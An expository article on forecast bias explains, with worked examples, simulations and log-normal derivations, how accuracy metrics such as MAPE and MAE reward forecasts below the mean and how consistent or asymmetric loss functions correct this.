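# Forecast bias from accuracy metrics and how asymmetric loss functions correct it

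## What forecast bias is and how a model acquires it

Forecast bias is a systematic tendency of forecasts to come out too high (over-forecasting) or too low (under-forecasting). Accuracy, by contrast, is how close forecasts come to the outcomes, whatever the direction of the error. A model can become more accurate by becoming more biased, because several of the most common measures of forecast error are lowest when the model predicts a number other than the average outcome. Forecasters of product demand, electricity load and economic growth all face this problem. One remedy is to train the model with an asymmetric loss function, which penalizes errors in one direction more heavily than errors in the other.

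Suppose a shop sells 100 units of one product over ten weeks. One forecaster predicts sales of 6 units every week, and another predicts 10.

| Week | Sales | Sales minus 6 | Size of error, % of sales | Sales minus 10 | Size of error, % of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 20 | −5 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | +2 | 25 | −2 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 50 | −6 | 150 |
| 4 | 20 | +14 | 70 | +10 | 50 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 67 |
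| 6 | 10 | +4 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | −1 | 20 | −5 | 100 |
| 8 | 24 | +18 | 75 | +14 | 58 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 67 |
| 10 | 12 | +6 | 50 | +2 | 17 |
| Total or average | 100 | +40 | 35.0 | 0 | 63.3 |

The average of each percentage column is that forecast's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). The forecast of 6 is far more accurate by this measure, with a MAPE of 35.0% against 63.3% for the forecast of 10. But it adds up to only 60 units when the shop sold 100, while the forecast of 10 matches total sales exactly. The more biased forecast has the lower MAPE because MAPE divides each error by that week's sales, so forecasting too high in a slow week produces a very large percentage error.

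Forecast errors of the same sign add up, rather than cancelling as errors of opposite sign do, in a stock of goods or in reserve capacity that a grid operator sizes from the sum of many local forecasts. A shop that ordered 6 units a week would end the ten weeks 40 units short.

### Terms and formulas

Forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error is an under-forecast. Some sources, such as the textbook chapter *Error measures*, subtract the actual value from the forecast instead, so anyone comparing published figures has to check the sign convention first. The average of the errors is the mean error. *A Comprehensive Survey of Regression Based Loss Functions for Time Series Forecasting* (Jadon, Patil and Jadon, 2022) lists it as "mean bias error". The mean error is +4 units a week for the forecast of 6 and zero for the forecast of 10.

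Bias is usually measured against the mean outcome, which is 10 for the ten weeks of sales. The median, the value with half the outcomes below it and half above, is 7, by convention the midpoint of the two middle values, 6 and 8. More generally, the τ-quantile (τ is the Greek letter tau) is the value that the outcome stays below with probability τ, so the median is the 0.5-quantile.

Every forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, at least implicitly, and these probabilities form a predictive distribution. A point forecast is the single number issued in place of that distribution. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, defines the optimal point forecast as the number that minimises the expected loss under the predictive distribution. Two forecasters who agree on the probabilities can therefore issue different numbers if their forecasts are scored with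 different loss functions.

In a test of Google's TimesFM-3, nearly all of the forecast bias came from using the median as the point forecast. The model, released in August 2026, forecasts series it was never trained on. It produces nine quantiles for each future period and uses the median as its point forecast. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested it on simulated intermittent demand, where about 70% of periods had no sales. The forecasts were scored by MASE, a measure introduced in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, which divides the mean absolute error by that of a naive forecast on the series' own history. Forecasting zero for every period gave the lowest MASE of any method. The model's medians came close to that score, but they were also too low by nearly as much as the zero forecast, with a mean error of +0.57 to +0.67 on the MASE scale. Using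 the average of the nine quantiles instead reduced the mean error to between +0.01 and +0.06, though MASE rose from 0.68–0.78 to 0.92–1.00. The model's predictive distribution was therefore about right on average.

A few terms concern how models are built. A loss function is the penalty that a model minimises in training. An error metric is the measure by which people judge the finished forecasts, and it may or may not equal the training loss. Validation data are past data that the modeller withholds from training and uses to choose between models or settings. With $y_t$ for the actual value in period $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of periods, the four standard measures are:

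$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2 \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat{y}_t|$$

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{y_t} \qquad \text{MPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{y_t-\hat{y}_t}{y_t}$$

Mean squared error (MSE), mean absolute error (MAE) and MAPE measure accuracy. Mean percentage error (MPE) keeps the sign, so it measures bias in percentage terms, and a negative value indicates over-forecasting. The ten weeks give these results:

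| Forecast | Mean error | MSE | MAE | MAPE | MPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 every week | +4 | 58.2 | 4.8 | 35.0% | +17.0% |
| 10 every week | 0 | 42.2 | 5.2 | 63.3% | −38.3% |

Only MSE ranks the forecast of 10 first. The MPE column indicates heavy over-forecasting even for a forecast that matches total sales exactly, because the slow weeks dominate the percentages.

A biased forecast can still be a good one. *Error measures* has an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. A flat forecast of 11 is unbiased and has an MAE of 1. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is half a unit too low every month, but its MAE is only 0.5 because it contains information about the pattern in demand. Adding half a unit would make it perfect. The forecast of 6 in the shop contains no such information, and its MAPE is lower only because of the level at which it is set.

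### Where a metric enters

A metric first affects forecasts when a program fits the model's parameters by minimizing the loss on the training data. The tutorial *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that minimizing squared errors pulls forecasts towards the mean, while minimizing absolute errors pulls them towards the median. The choice between them can introduce bias when the data are skewed, but not when the distribution is symmetric, because the mean and median are then the same. Electricity load forecasts are usually evaluated with MAPE, so training on MAPE as well optimizes the model for the measure its users will apply. *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* (2020) accepts this reason but warns that the resulting forecasts may be biased, because nothing in MAPE directly pushes bias towards zero.

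Changing the training loss is not enough to prevent bias, because people also use metrics to choose between finished models. *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019), a post on the blog Modern Forecasting, argues that choosing by a metric gives the forecasts that metric's properties, however the candidates were estimated. It demonstrates this with 150 artificial observations, around 60% of them zeros. One candidate forecasts the average of the first 100 observations and the other always forecasts zero. On the last 50 observations, the zero forecast has the lower MAE (12.4 against 15.4) and the average has the lower MSE (265 against 418). Neither candidate was trained on MAE, but a company that chose by MAE would plan for no sales.

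Gneiting shows the same effect in a simulation of a volatile asset value over 100,000 days. A "statistician" who knows the true process forecasts the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" who knows nothing about it always forecasts 0.05, about a twentieth of the long-run average. The statistician has a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and a percentage error about eighteen times smaller.

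How often this happens depends partly on how many organisations choose forecasting methods by MAPE, and many do. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collects, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, finds that selection by MAPE systematically favours methods that predict too low, and adds that practitioners generally do not know this.

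*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical comparison, however, found only small discrepancies between error measures in how they rank forecasting methods. But two measures can agree on the best method even when that method forecasts too low. The shape of the data probably explains much of the disagreement in the evidence. When Ebrahim and colleagues replaced TimesFM-3's median with the mean of its quantiles, accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 on seven of their nine simulated processes. The exceptions were a series with a sudden jump in level and one with intermittent demand.

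The choice of metric seems to matter for spare parts. In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) used a common rule to set stock levels from 38 forecasting methods, then replayed 20,330 real orders from a logistics contract. An order counted as filled only if every part in it was available. Methods that ranked higher on accuracy tended to rank lower on orders filled, with a rank correlation of −0.555. The more accurate methods tended to be unbiased or to under-forecast. TimesFM, from the same family as the model above, filled 54% of orders, while Croston's method, a classic technique for intermittent demand, filled 86% with almost four times the stock. On a separate sample of 500 parts, TimesFM under-forecast by 8.3 units per part over twelve months and Croston's method over-forecast by 8.9. When each method was instead given its own cost-minimising safety margin, the correlation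 shrank to −0.278 and was no longer statistically significant.

The remaining way for bias to enter is through rewards. When a bonus, a contract or a prize depends on a metric, forecasters have a reason to aim at it. For example, GdF ecometering ran an electricity-consumption forecasting contest with MAPE as the quality measure, according to *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016). *Error measures* describes how a statistically savvy forecaster whose employer tracks MAPE may be tempted to cut the software's forecasts by, say, 10%. In the ten-week example, this cut lowers each forecast from 10 to 9. MAPE improves from 63.3% to 55.0%, and the forecast total drops to 90 units. The software may have fitted its model by squared error and produced unbiased forecasts before the cut.

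Forecasts can also appear biased when nobody specifies the metric. In a passage Gneiting quotes, the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams note that users often presume forecasts of quantities such as firm profit and GDP are means. But the forecasters were not asked for means, and some may report medians, other quantiles or modes. A user can then find "bias" in a panel even if every forecaster reported their beliefs faithfully.

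### Three kinds of bias

The bias described so far improves a forecast's score on the metric. It comes from reducing the predictive distribution to a single number, so it would remain even if that distribution were perfect, and more data or a larger network will not remove it.

Bias can also come from a faulty model or changed conditions, which make the predictive distribution itself wrong. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* attributes such bias to wrong model assumptions and, mostly, to training samples that under-represent the full range of outcomes. Structural breaks, or sudden changes in a series, can have the same effect on a model that was sound when it was trained. Ebrahim and colleagues report a clear model fault in TimesFM-3 and two other pre-trained models. On a simulated growth process that levels off, all three forecast a decline at horizons of 25 to 48 steps, although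 the level stayed flat. The noise was symmetric, so the mean and median coincide, and the choice between them cannot explain the error.

Some biases could be classed either as rewarded by the loss or as modelling faults. Amazon's devices business found that many of its demand models were under-forecasting, and *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) links the problem to the practice of fitting them to the logarithm of sales. A model that minimises squared error on logarithms predicts the average logarithm. Converting that back to units gives the geometric mean, which is below the ordinary mean whenever outcomes vary. For the ten weeks of sales it is 8.4, against a mean of 10. It makes more sense to treat this bias as a modelling fault, because the modeller usually takes logarithms to reduce skew, with no intention of forecasting a geometric mean.

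Finally, a planner may want bias because one kind of error costs more than the other. *How Periodic Forecast Updates Influence MRP Planning Parameters* (2024) simulates a factory whose customers revise their order forecasts as delivery approaches. When customers' early forecasts were persistently too low, the factory released too few production orders and risked backorders and penalties. When they were too high, it built up buffer stock, which cost money to hold but absorbed sudden increases in demand. Over-forecasts led to lower costs than unbiased forecasts when the factory used a low to medium share of its capacity. Unbiased forecasts were cheaper only in some cases of high use. Over-forecasting also helped in the spare-parts study, where only methods that over-forecast met the target of filling at least 80% of orders for at least 80% of the equipment fleets. Those methods held 1.2 to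 1.5 times as much stock as a method that repeats the last observation. A planner can set the direction and strength of such a bias with the pinball loss, which weights under-forecasts and over-forecasts unequally.

One forecast can have all three kinds, and they can hide each other. If average sales in the shop fell from 10 to 6 units a week, the forecast of 6 would show a mean error of zero. The metric would still reward low forecasts, and the bias would return as soon as someone refitted the model to the new sales.

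## Working out which forecast a metric rewards

Anyone who can write down the predictive distribution can work out which forecast a metric rewards, by finding the number with the lowest expected loss. With $Y$ for the unknown outcome, $F$ for the predictive distribution and $L$ for the loss, the optimal point forecast is

$$\hat{y}^{*}=\arg\min_{\hat{y}}\;\mathbb{E}_F\left[L(\hat{y},Y)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Statisticians call this number the Bayes rule. As Gneiting notes, it stays the same if the loss is multiplied by a positive constant or gains a term that depends only on the outcome. In the calculations below, the shop's ten weeks of sales stand in for a predictive distribution, with a probability of one tenth for each week's figure.

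### Squared error and absolute error

For squared error, let $\mu$ be the mean of the distribution and split the error into two parts, $Y-\hat{y}=(Y-\mu)+(\mu-\hat{y})$. Squaring and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-\hat{y})^2=\mathbb{E}(Y-\mu)^2+(\mu-\hat{y})^2$$

because the cross term, $2(\mu-\hat{y})\,\mathbb{E}(Y-\mu)$, is zero. The first term on the right is the variance, which no choice of forecast can change. The second term is zero only when the forecast equals the mean, so the mean is optimal. The formula also gives the price of bias: a forecast that is $d$ units away from the mean adds $d^2$ to the MSE. The shop's sales have a variance of 42.2, so the forecast of 6 has an MSE of 42.2 + 4² = 58.2.

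For absolute error, start from any forecast and raise it by a small step $\delta$. The error shrinks by $\delta$ for outcomes above the forecast and grows by $\delta$ for outcomes at or below it. The expected loss therefore changes by about

$$\delta\,\left[P(Y\le\hat{y})-P(Y>\hat{y})\right]$$

Raising the forecast lowers the expected loss as long as more than half of the probability lies above it. This stops at the median, where the probabilities above and below the forecast are equal. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the same condition for estimating an unknown parameter, with half of the probability below the estimate.

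The shop's sales, in order of size, are 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 24. Five values are 6 or less and five are 8 or more, so every forecast from 6 to 8 has an MAE of 4.8. Raising the forecast from 8 to 10 moves it closer to four values and further from the other six, so the MAE rises to 5.2.

The median does not depend on how far each outcome is from the forecast. If the shop had sold 124 units in its best week instead of 24, the mean would double from 10 to 20, but the median would still be 7. This is why the median is usually below the mean in right-skewed data, where a few outcomes are very large.

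*What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) illustrates the gap between the mean and the median with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed. Its mean is about 4.5 and its median about 2.5. If a model learned this distribution perfectly and issued the median each time, its forecasts would add up to little more than half of the long-run total. The gap grows with the variability of the outcomes, because the mean of a log-normal distribution is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times its median, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. At $\sigma$ = 0.5 the median is 12% below the mean, and at $\sigma$ = 1 it is 39% below.

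*The Bayesian Way* points out that transformations that preserve order, such as taking logarithms, do not change which value is the median. This is a practical advantage because a model that minimises absolute error on the logarithm of sales forecasts the median of sales once its output is converted back. It therefore avoids the extra bias that Amazon's teams found in models fitted by squared error on logarithms, but its forecasts will still be too low on average if the median is below the mean.

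### Adding up medians

The mean of total sales is the sum of each product's mean sales, but the median of total sales usually isn't the sum of the products' medians. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example of two series that follow the same right-skewed gamma distribution, with a mean of 2 and a median of about 1.678. The median of their total depends on how the two series move together.

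| Relation between the two series | Sum of the two medians | Median of the total | Mean of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.356 | 3.672 | 4 |
| Correlation of 0.78 | 3.356 | 3.420 | 4 |
| Correlation of −0.66 | 3.356 | 3.828 | 4 |

In all three cases the sum of the medians is the lowest of the three figures. The gap widens as the number of series grows. With 100 independent products of this kind, mean total sales would be 200 and the median of the total would be about 199.7, but the separate medians would sum to only 167.8. A retailer could have an almost unbiased forecast for the whole warehouse and product forecasts that add up to 16% less, even though both came from the same predictive distribution and minimised MAE.

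Many companies require coherent forecasts, meaning that the forecasts for individual shops must add up to the forecast for the region. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* concludes that only squared error, or a measure built from weighted sums of squared errors, makes sense for judging such forecasts, unless the predictive distributions are symmetric. That seems right for planning systems that use the sum of many small forecasts to decide how much stock to buy.

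### Metrics that only rescale MAE

Some metrics, such as MASE and the total-weighted percentage error (wMAPE), divide MAE by a number that the forecast cannot affect. wMAPE is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actual values. For the shop, it is 48% for the forecast of 6 and 52% for the forecast of 10, the same order as under MAE. Like MAE, both metrics reward the median, whereas ordinary MAPE rewards a lower number. Kolassa (2016) makes this point about MASE and wMAPE in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, and advises reporting bias alongside them.

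The divisor matters more when a metric averages over many series, because it sets the weight of each series. On Chin and colleagues' spare-parts data, scaling each part's error before averaging put a weighted moving average first, while pooling the errors before dividing put pre-trained models ahead. Reweighting can change which method ranks first, but under standard MASE the best forecast for each series is still its median.

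### Demand with many zeros

Absolute error causes the most trouble with intermittent demand. Suppose a product sells nothing on 60% of days and 5 units on each of the other days, for an average of 2 units a day. For any forecast between 0 and 5, the expected absolute error is

$$0.6\,\hat{y}+0.4\,(5-\hat{y})=2+0.2\,\hat{y}$$

which is lowest at zero. Forecasting the true average of 2 raises the MAE from 2.0 to 2.4. The MSE moves the other way, from 10 for the zero forecast to 6 for the average. Over 30 days the shop would sell about 60 units, and the forecast with the best MAE would have told it to stock none.

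Zero would have the lowest MAE however much the product sold on its busy days, even if it sold 500 units on each. But the result depends heavily on the share of zeros. If that share fell from 60% to 49%, the mean would rise only from 2 to 2.55, but the median would jump from 0 to 5. MAE would then reward a forecast almost twice as high as average sales.

Absolute error does not always reward under-forecasting, even in right-skewed data. Kolassa considers Poisson-distributed demand, a standard model for counts of independent events, with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units. The MAE-optimal forecast is zero in all three cases. At a mean of 0.7, though, the probability of no sales is just under one half, so the optimal forecast becomes 1, which is 43% above the mean. Forecasting longer periods often reduces the problem. If the days in the example above are independent, weekly sales have a mean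 of 14 and a median of 15.

This is why TimesFM-3's medians scored so well on simulated intermittent demand. In the test by Ebrahim and colleagues, the medians' MASE was 21.7% to 26.5% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method, but their RMSSE, a scaled form of root mean squared error, was worse than the classical methods' at every series length. Chin and colleagues multiplied an earlier TimesFM model's forecasts for 500 spare parts by a series of factors between 0.5 and 2. The original forecasts were too low, and it took a factor of about 1.39 to remove the bias. But a factor of 0.75 gave the best score on their variant of MASE, even though it reduced the forecasts to only about 54% of actual demand.

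### Gneiting's simulation and his remedy

Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset shows what happens when people score forecasts without saying which number they want. The asset's value each day is the square of a normally distributed variable with mean zero. The variance of that variable, $\sigma_t^2$, changes from day to day in response to recent values and equals the mean of the asset's value that day. The statistician forecasts this mean exactly, the pessimist always forecasts 0.05, and an optimist always forecasts 5, about five times the long-run average. A fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", knows as much as the statistician but learns the metric in advance and issues the optimal forecast for it.

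| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error (1 = 100%) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

If Mr. Bayes is excluded, each of the other three forecasters wins on at least one metric. The percentage errors are enormous because the asset's value is sometimes very close to zero. Relative error divides the absolute error by the forecast, so a high forecast makes every error look smaller. This is why the optimist beats the statistician on that metric.

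The statistician loses to the pessimist on absolute error because the distribution is so skewed that its median is only 0.455 times its mean. The statistician forecasts the mean, which is more than twice the best forecast for absolute error. Mr. Bayes forecasts the median, $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$, and beats the pessimist easily with a score of 0.86. For relative error, the best forecast for the same asset is $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$, more than five times as high. Knowing the process helps under all four metrics, but only if the forecaster also knows which metric applies.

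Gneiting proposes two ways to avoid such results. The first is to announce the metric in advance, so that every forecaster can do what Mr. Bayes does. The second is to ask for a particular feature of the predictive distribution, such as its mean or a quantile, and to score the answers with a loss that is consistent for that feature. If $T(F)$ is the feature that the forecaster should report, a loss is consistent for it when

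$$\mathbb{E}_F\left[L(T(F),Y)\right]\le\mathbb{E}_F\left[L(\hat{y},Y)\right]$$

for every forecast $\hat{y}$ and every distribution $F$ under consideration. In other words, a forecaster who follows the instruction can never expect a worse score than one who ignores it. The loss is strictly consistent if every other answer has a higher expected loss. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean when the variance is finite. The idea goes back to the meteorologists Murphy and Daan, who wrote in 1985 that an evaluation measure should match the "directive" given to forecasters.

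Squared error is not the only loss with this property for the mean. Under weak conditions, the consistent losses for the mean are those of the form

$$L(\hat{y},y)=\varphi(y)-\varphi(\hat{y})-\varphi'(\hat{y})\,(y-\hat{y})$$

where $\varphi$ is a convex function, one that curves upwards. They are known as Bregman functions. Choosing $\varphi(y)=y^2$ gives squared error. Choosing $\varphi(y)=-\log y$, for outcomes above zero, gives

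$$L(\hat{y},y)=\frac{y}{\hat{y}}-\log\frac{y}{\hat{y}}-1$$

which depends only on the ratio of the actual value to the forecast. A company that sells both cheap screws and expensive engines may want a measure of this kind, because it treats a forecast at half of actual sales in the same way for both. Unlike MAPE, it still rewards the mean, which is 10 units for the shop. Some features of a distribution have no consistent loss at all. One is conditional value-at-risk, which banks use to describe the average loss in the worst cases.

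Weighting errors can undo a metric's consistency. If the shop weighted each week's squared error by that week's sales, perhaps because busy weeks matter more, the optimal forecast would rise from 10 to 14.2. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proves that weights that depend on the forecasts can also make a biased forecast score better than the mean. Fixed weights for different products do not cause this problem because they do not vary with the outcome or the forecast.

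The training loss determines which forecast a model learns to make, just as a metric announced in advance does for a forecaster. Rostami-Tabar recommends starting from the decision that the forecast will support, working out which feature of the distribution that decision needs, and then using one consistent loss for both training and evaluation. *QuitoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,290 series, instead trains its five deep learning models on squared error and ranks all its models by MAE. This is harmless on symmetric series, but on skewed ones those five models are trained to forecast the mean while the ranking rewards the median. Modern Forecasting allows the loss and the metric to differ as long as the metric fits the problem. This is reasonable for testing how well a model meets a particular need, but less so for testing which model has learned more from the data.

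### When the choice of metric changes the ranking

Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, applied this reasoning to the M4 forecasting competition. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* restates the argument that a forecaster's beliefs form a distribution and that different error measures reward different one-number summaries of it. So no single number is best under every measure, except in special cases. The mean and the median coincide when the distribution is symmetric, but the optimum under MAPE differs even then. M4 scored each entry by both MASE and sMAPE, which divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast. A single set of forecasts could not, in general, be optimal for both.

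Kolassa concludes that forecasters should usually issue different forecasts for different measures. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) does not go that far, but it reports four measures instead of one because rankings can change with the measure. Reporting more measures shows when rankings disagree, but it does not make a median forecast any better at predicting a total.

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, however, compared average ranks and found that error measures rank methods in much the same way, with especially small discrepancies between measures of the same type. Cerqueira et al. (2025), in *ModelRadar*, likewise write that most metrics rank the same model best if the sample is large enough. Ebrahim and colleagues report similar results for 1,000 monthly series from M4. The same four competition entries lead under both sMAPE and MASE, with only third and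 fourth place swapped.

Knowing the size of the effect makes the two positions easier to reconcile. For the gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678, forecasting the mean instead of the median raises the MAE by only about 3%, and forecasting the median instead of the mean raises the MSE by about 5%. The best and worst methods in the M4 comparison differ by far more. A forecast that repeats last year's values has a MASE 47% higher than the leading entry's. When methods differ this much in how well they follow trends and seasons, almost any measure will rank them in roughly the same order. But a forecast whose MSE is only about 5% above the minimum can still be 16% below the mean, so two measures can both rank a biased forecast first.

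Average ranks also don't reflect the size of errors. On intermittent series, Ebrahim and colleagues found that TimesFM-3 had a lower mean error than a naive forecast at every series length, even though it was slightly less accurate on 64.5% to 72.0% of the series. Its advantage came from a minority of series on which the naive forecast failed badly, so counting wins alone would not show it.

Kolassa's argument is strongest when the data are highly skewed or full of zeros and the candidate forecasts differ mainly in level. M4 contains no intermittent series. In the example with 60% zeros, changing the forecast from the average to zero lowers the MAE by 17% and raises the MSE by 67%, which is enough to reverse most rankings. A larger sample does not help in such cases, because each metric rewards a different forecast. Gneiting's simulation has 100,000 forecasts and still produces three different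 winners, depending on the metric.

The conflict between accuracy and service in the spare-parts study also depends on the type of data. Chin and colleagues repeated the comparison on retail series with few zeros in the test period, measuring service as the share of demand periods that each method could serve in full from stock. More accurate methods tended to give better service on the retail series, with a rank correlation of +0.359. By the same measure, they tended to give worse service on the industrial spare parts, where 70% of months had no demand and the correlation was −0.582.

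## Finding how far MAPE pulls forecasts down

Under MAPE, a miss of one unit costs the shop 25% in a week with 4 sales but only about 4% in a week with 24. With $f(y)$ for the probability density of the outcome, the expected percentage error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|Y-\hat{y}|}{Y}\right]=\int_0^\infty |y-\hat{y}|\,\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy$$

This is an expected absolute error in which each outcome $y$ has an extra weight of $1/y$. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median, so expected MAPE is lowest at the median of the reweighted distribution, the value with half of the total weight on either side. Gneiting derives this from a theorem that covers any weight depending only on the outcome, and calls the value the (−1)-median, after the exponent of $y$. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for actuaries and machine learning practitioners, lists MAPE as strictly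 consistent for the (−1)-median. Few users of a forecast would think to request this value.

For the shop, the ten weights add up to 1.383, half of which is 0.692. The weeks with sales of 4, 5 and 5 contribute 0.65, and the next week, with sales of 6, takes the running total past half. A constant forecast of 6 therefore minimizes MAPE, but it is 40% below the mean and 14% below the median.

MAPE gives low outcomes more weight than high ones, so the forecast that minimizes it is never above the median, though it can be above the mean. Suppose a power station generates 100 megawatts on nine days out of ten and 50 on the tenth, for a mean of 95. Dividing each outcome's probability by its value gives weights of 0.9/100 = 0.009 for the normal days and 0.1/50 = 0.002 for the bad ones, so the best forecast is 100. Its MAPE is 10%, against 13.5% for the mean. Demand data are usually skewed the other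 way, so the median is already below the mean, and MAPE pulls forecasts even lower.

### What the 100% limit explains

The percentage error of an under-forecast can't exceed 100%, because the lowest sensible forecast is zero, while the percentage error of an over-forecast has no limit. This difference is a common explanation for the low forecasts, and Kolassa gives it in an answer on the statistics forum Cross Validated. It can't be the whole cause, because squared error has the same pattern. When sales are 10, a forecast can be too low by at most 10 units and too high by any number, yet forecasting the mean still minimizes expected squared error.

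MAPE also pulls forecasts down when every error is far below 100%. Suppose demand is either 80 or 120, with equal probability. A forecast of 80 has a MAPE of 16.7%, a forecast of 100 has 20.8% and a forecast of 120 has 25%. The best forecast by MAPE is 20% below the mean, although none of these forecasts is ever wrong by more than 50%.

The explanation leaves out that over-forecasts and under-forecasts happen at different outcomes. For any one outcome, MAPE is symmetric, a point that *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, credits to Goodwin and Lawton. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an error of 10%. But a forecast near the middle of the possible outcomes is too high only when demand turns out low, which is when MAPE divides by a small number.

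The limit matters when outcomes are very uncertain. A forecast of zero always has a MAPE of 100%, so any method with a higher MAPE does worse than always forecasting zero. Gneiting's volatile asset is the extreme case, because its value comes so close to zero that the best forecast under MAPE is the smallest positive number available.

Even specialists have got the direction of the effect wrong. According to Hyndsight, Armstrong pointed out in 1985 that MAPE favours low estimates, but the 2006 paper by Hyndman and Koehler that introduced MASE stated the opposite. Hyndman suspects that he and Koehler were thinking of a forecast that is too high as a positive error. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (2026) repeats the mistake, choosing its models by MAPE partly on the ground that MAPE penalises under-forecasting more. A dealer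 who used MAPE to avoid low price estimates would favour models that produce them.

### Rolling a die

*Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)* (Kolassa and Martin, 2011) treats each roll of a fair die as one period's demand, so the demand distribution has no skew. The mean is 3.5, and every forecast from 3 to 4 has the lowest possible MAE. For MAPE, the weights of the six faces are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. The weight of the first face is just short of half the total, and adding the second brings the sum to 1.5, so the best forecast under MAPE is 2.

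| Forecast for every roll | MAPE | Forecast total for 600 rolls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 600 |
| 2 | 51.7% | 1,200 |
| 3 | 60.8% | 1,800 |
| 3.5 | 71.0% | 2,100 |
| 4 | 81.1% | 2,400 |

The expected total for 600 rolls is 2,100, so the forecast with the best MAPE would leave a planner 43% short. Even a forecast of 1, the lowest possible roll, has a lower MAPE than a forecast of 3. Much of this is due to rolls of 1. With a forecast of 3.5, a roll of 1 is an error of 250% and accounts for 42 of the 71 percentage points of MAPE.

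Kolassa attributes the result to the die's high coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Adding a constant to every face tests this, because it raises the mean without changing the standard deviation. With faces numbered 11 to 16, the best forecast under MAPE is 13, which is 3.7% below the mean. With faces numbered 101 to 106, it is 103, which is 0.5% below the mean.

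For the same reason, economists can get very different results depending on how they express a forecast. *Mean absolute percentage error and bias in economic forecasting* (McKenzie, 2011) shows in a theoretical model how forecasters whose loss depends on absolute percentage error may bias their predictions downwards. Suppose an economy will grow by 1%, 2% or 3%, with equal probability. Under MAPE, the best forecast of the growth rate is 1%, half the mean. For the level of GDP, the possible outcomes are 101%, 102% and 103% of last year's figure, and the best forecast is 102%, the same as the mean.

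### How the pull grows with uncertainty

The lognormal distribution gives a formula for the size of the pull. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm $x=\log y$, weighting by $1/y$ means multiplying the density of $x$ by $e^{-x}$. Completing the square gives

$$e^{-x}\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}\;\propto\;e^{-(x-(\mu-\sigma^2))^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The reweighted distribution is also lognormal, with the same $\sigma$ and $\mu$ lowered by $\sigma^2$. The MAPE optimum is its median, $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$. Similar steps give the optimum for squared percentage error, $(y-\hat{y})^2/y^2$, and for the error relative to the forecast, $|y-\hat{y}|/\hat{y}$. The last four columns below show how far each optimum is from the mean.

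| Metric | Optimal forecast | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$ (the mean) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute error | $e^{\mu}$ (the median) | −0.5% | −4.4% | −11.8% | −39.3% |
| MAPE | $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$ | −1.5% | −12.6% | −31.3% | −77.7% |
| Squared percentage error | $e^{\mu-1.5\sigma^2}$ | −2.0% | −16.5% | −39.3% | −86.5% |
| Error relative to the forecast | $e^{\mu+\sigma^2}$ | +0.5% | +4.6% | +13.3% | +64.9% |

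The forecast that minimizes MAPE is $e^{-1.5\sigma^2}$ times the mean. When $\sigma$ is 0.1, about two thirds of outcomes are within roughly 10% of the median, and the forecast is only 1.5% below the mean. While $\sigma$ is small, doubling it makes this gap about four times as large. On a logarithmic scale, a third of the gap is the distance from the mean to the median, which MAE would also produce, and the rest comes from dividing each error by the actual value.

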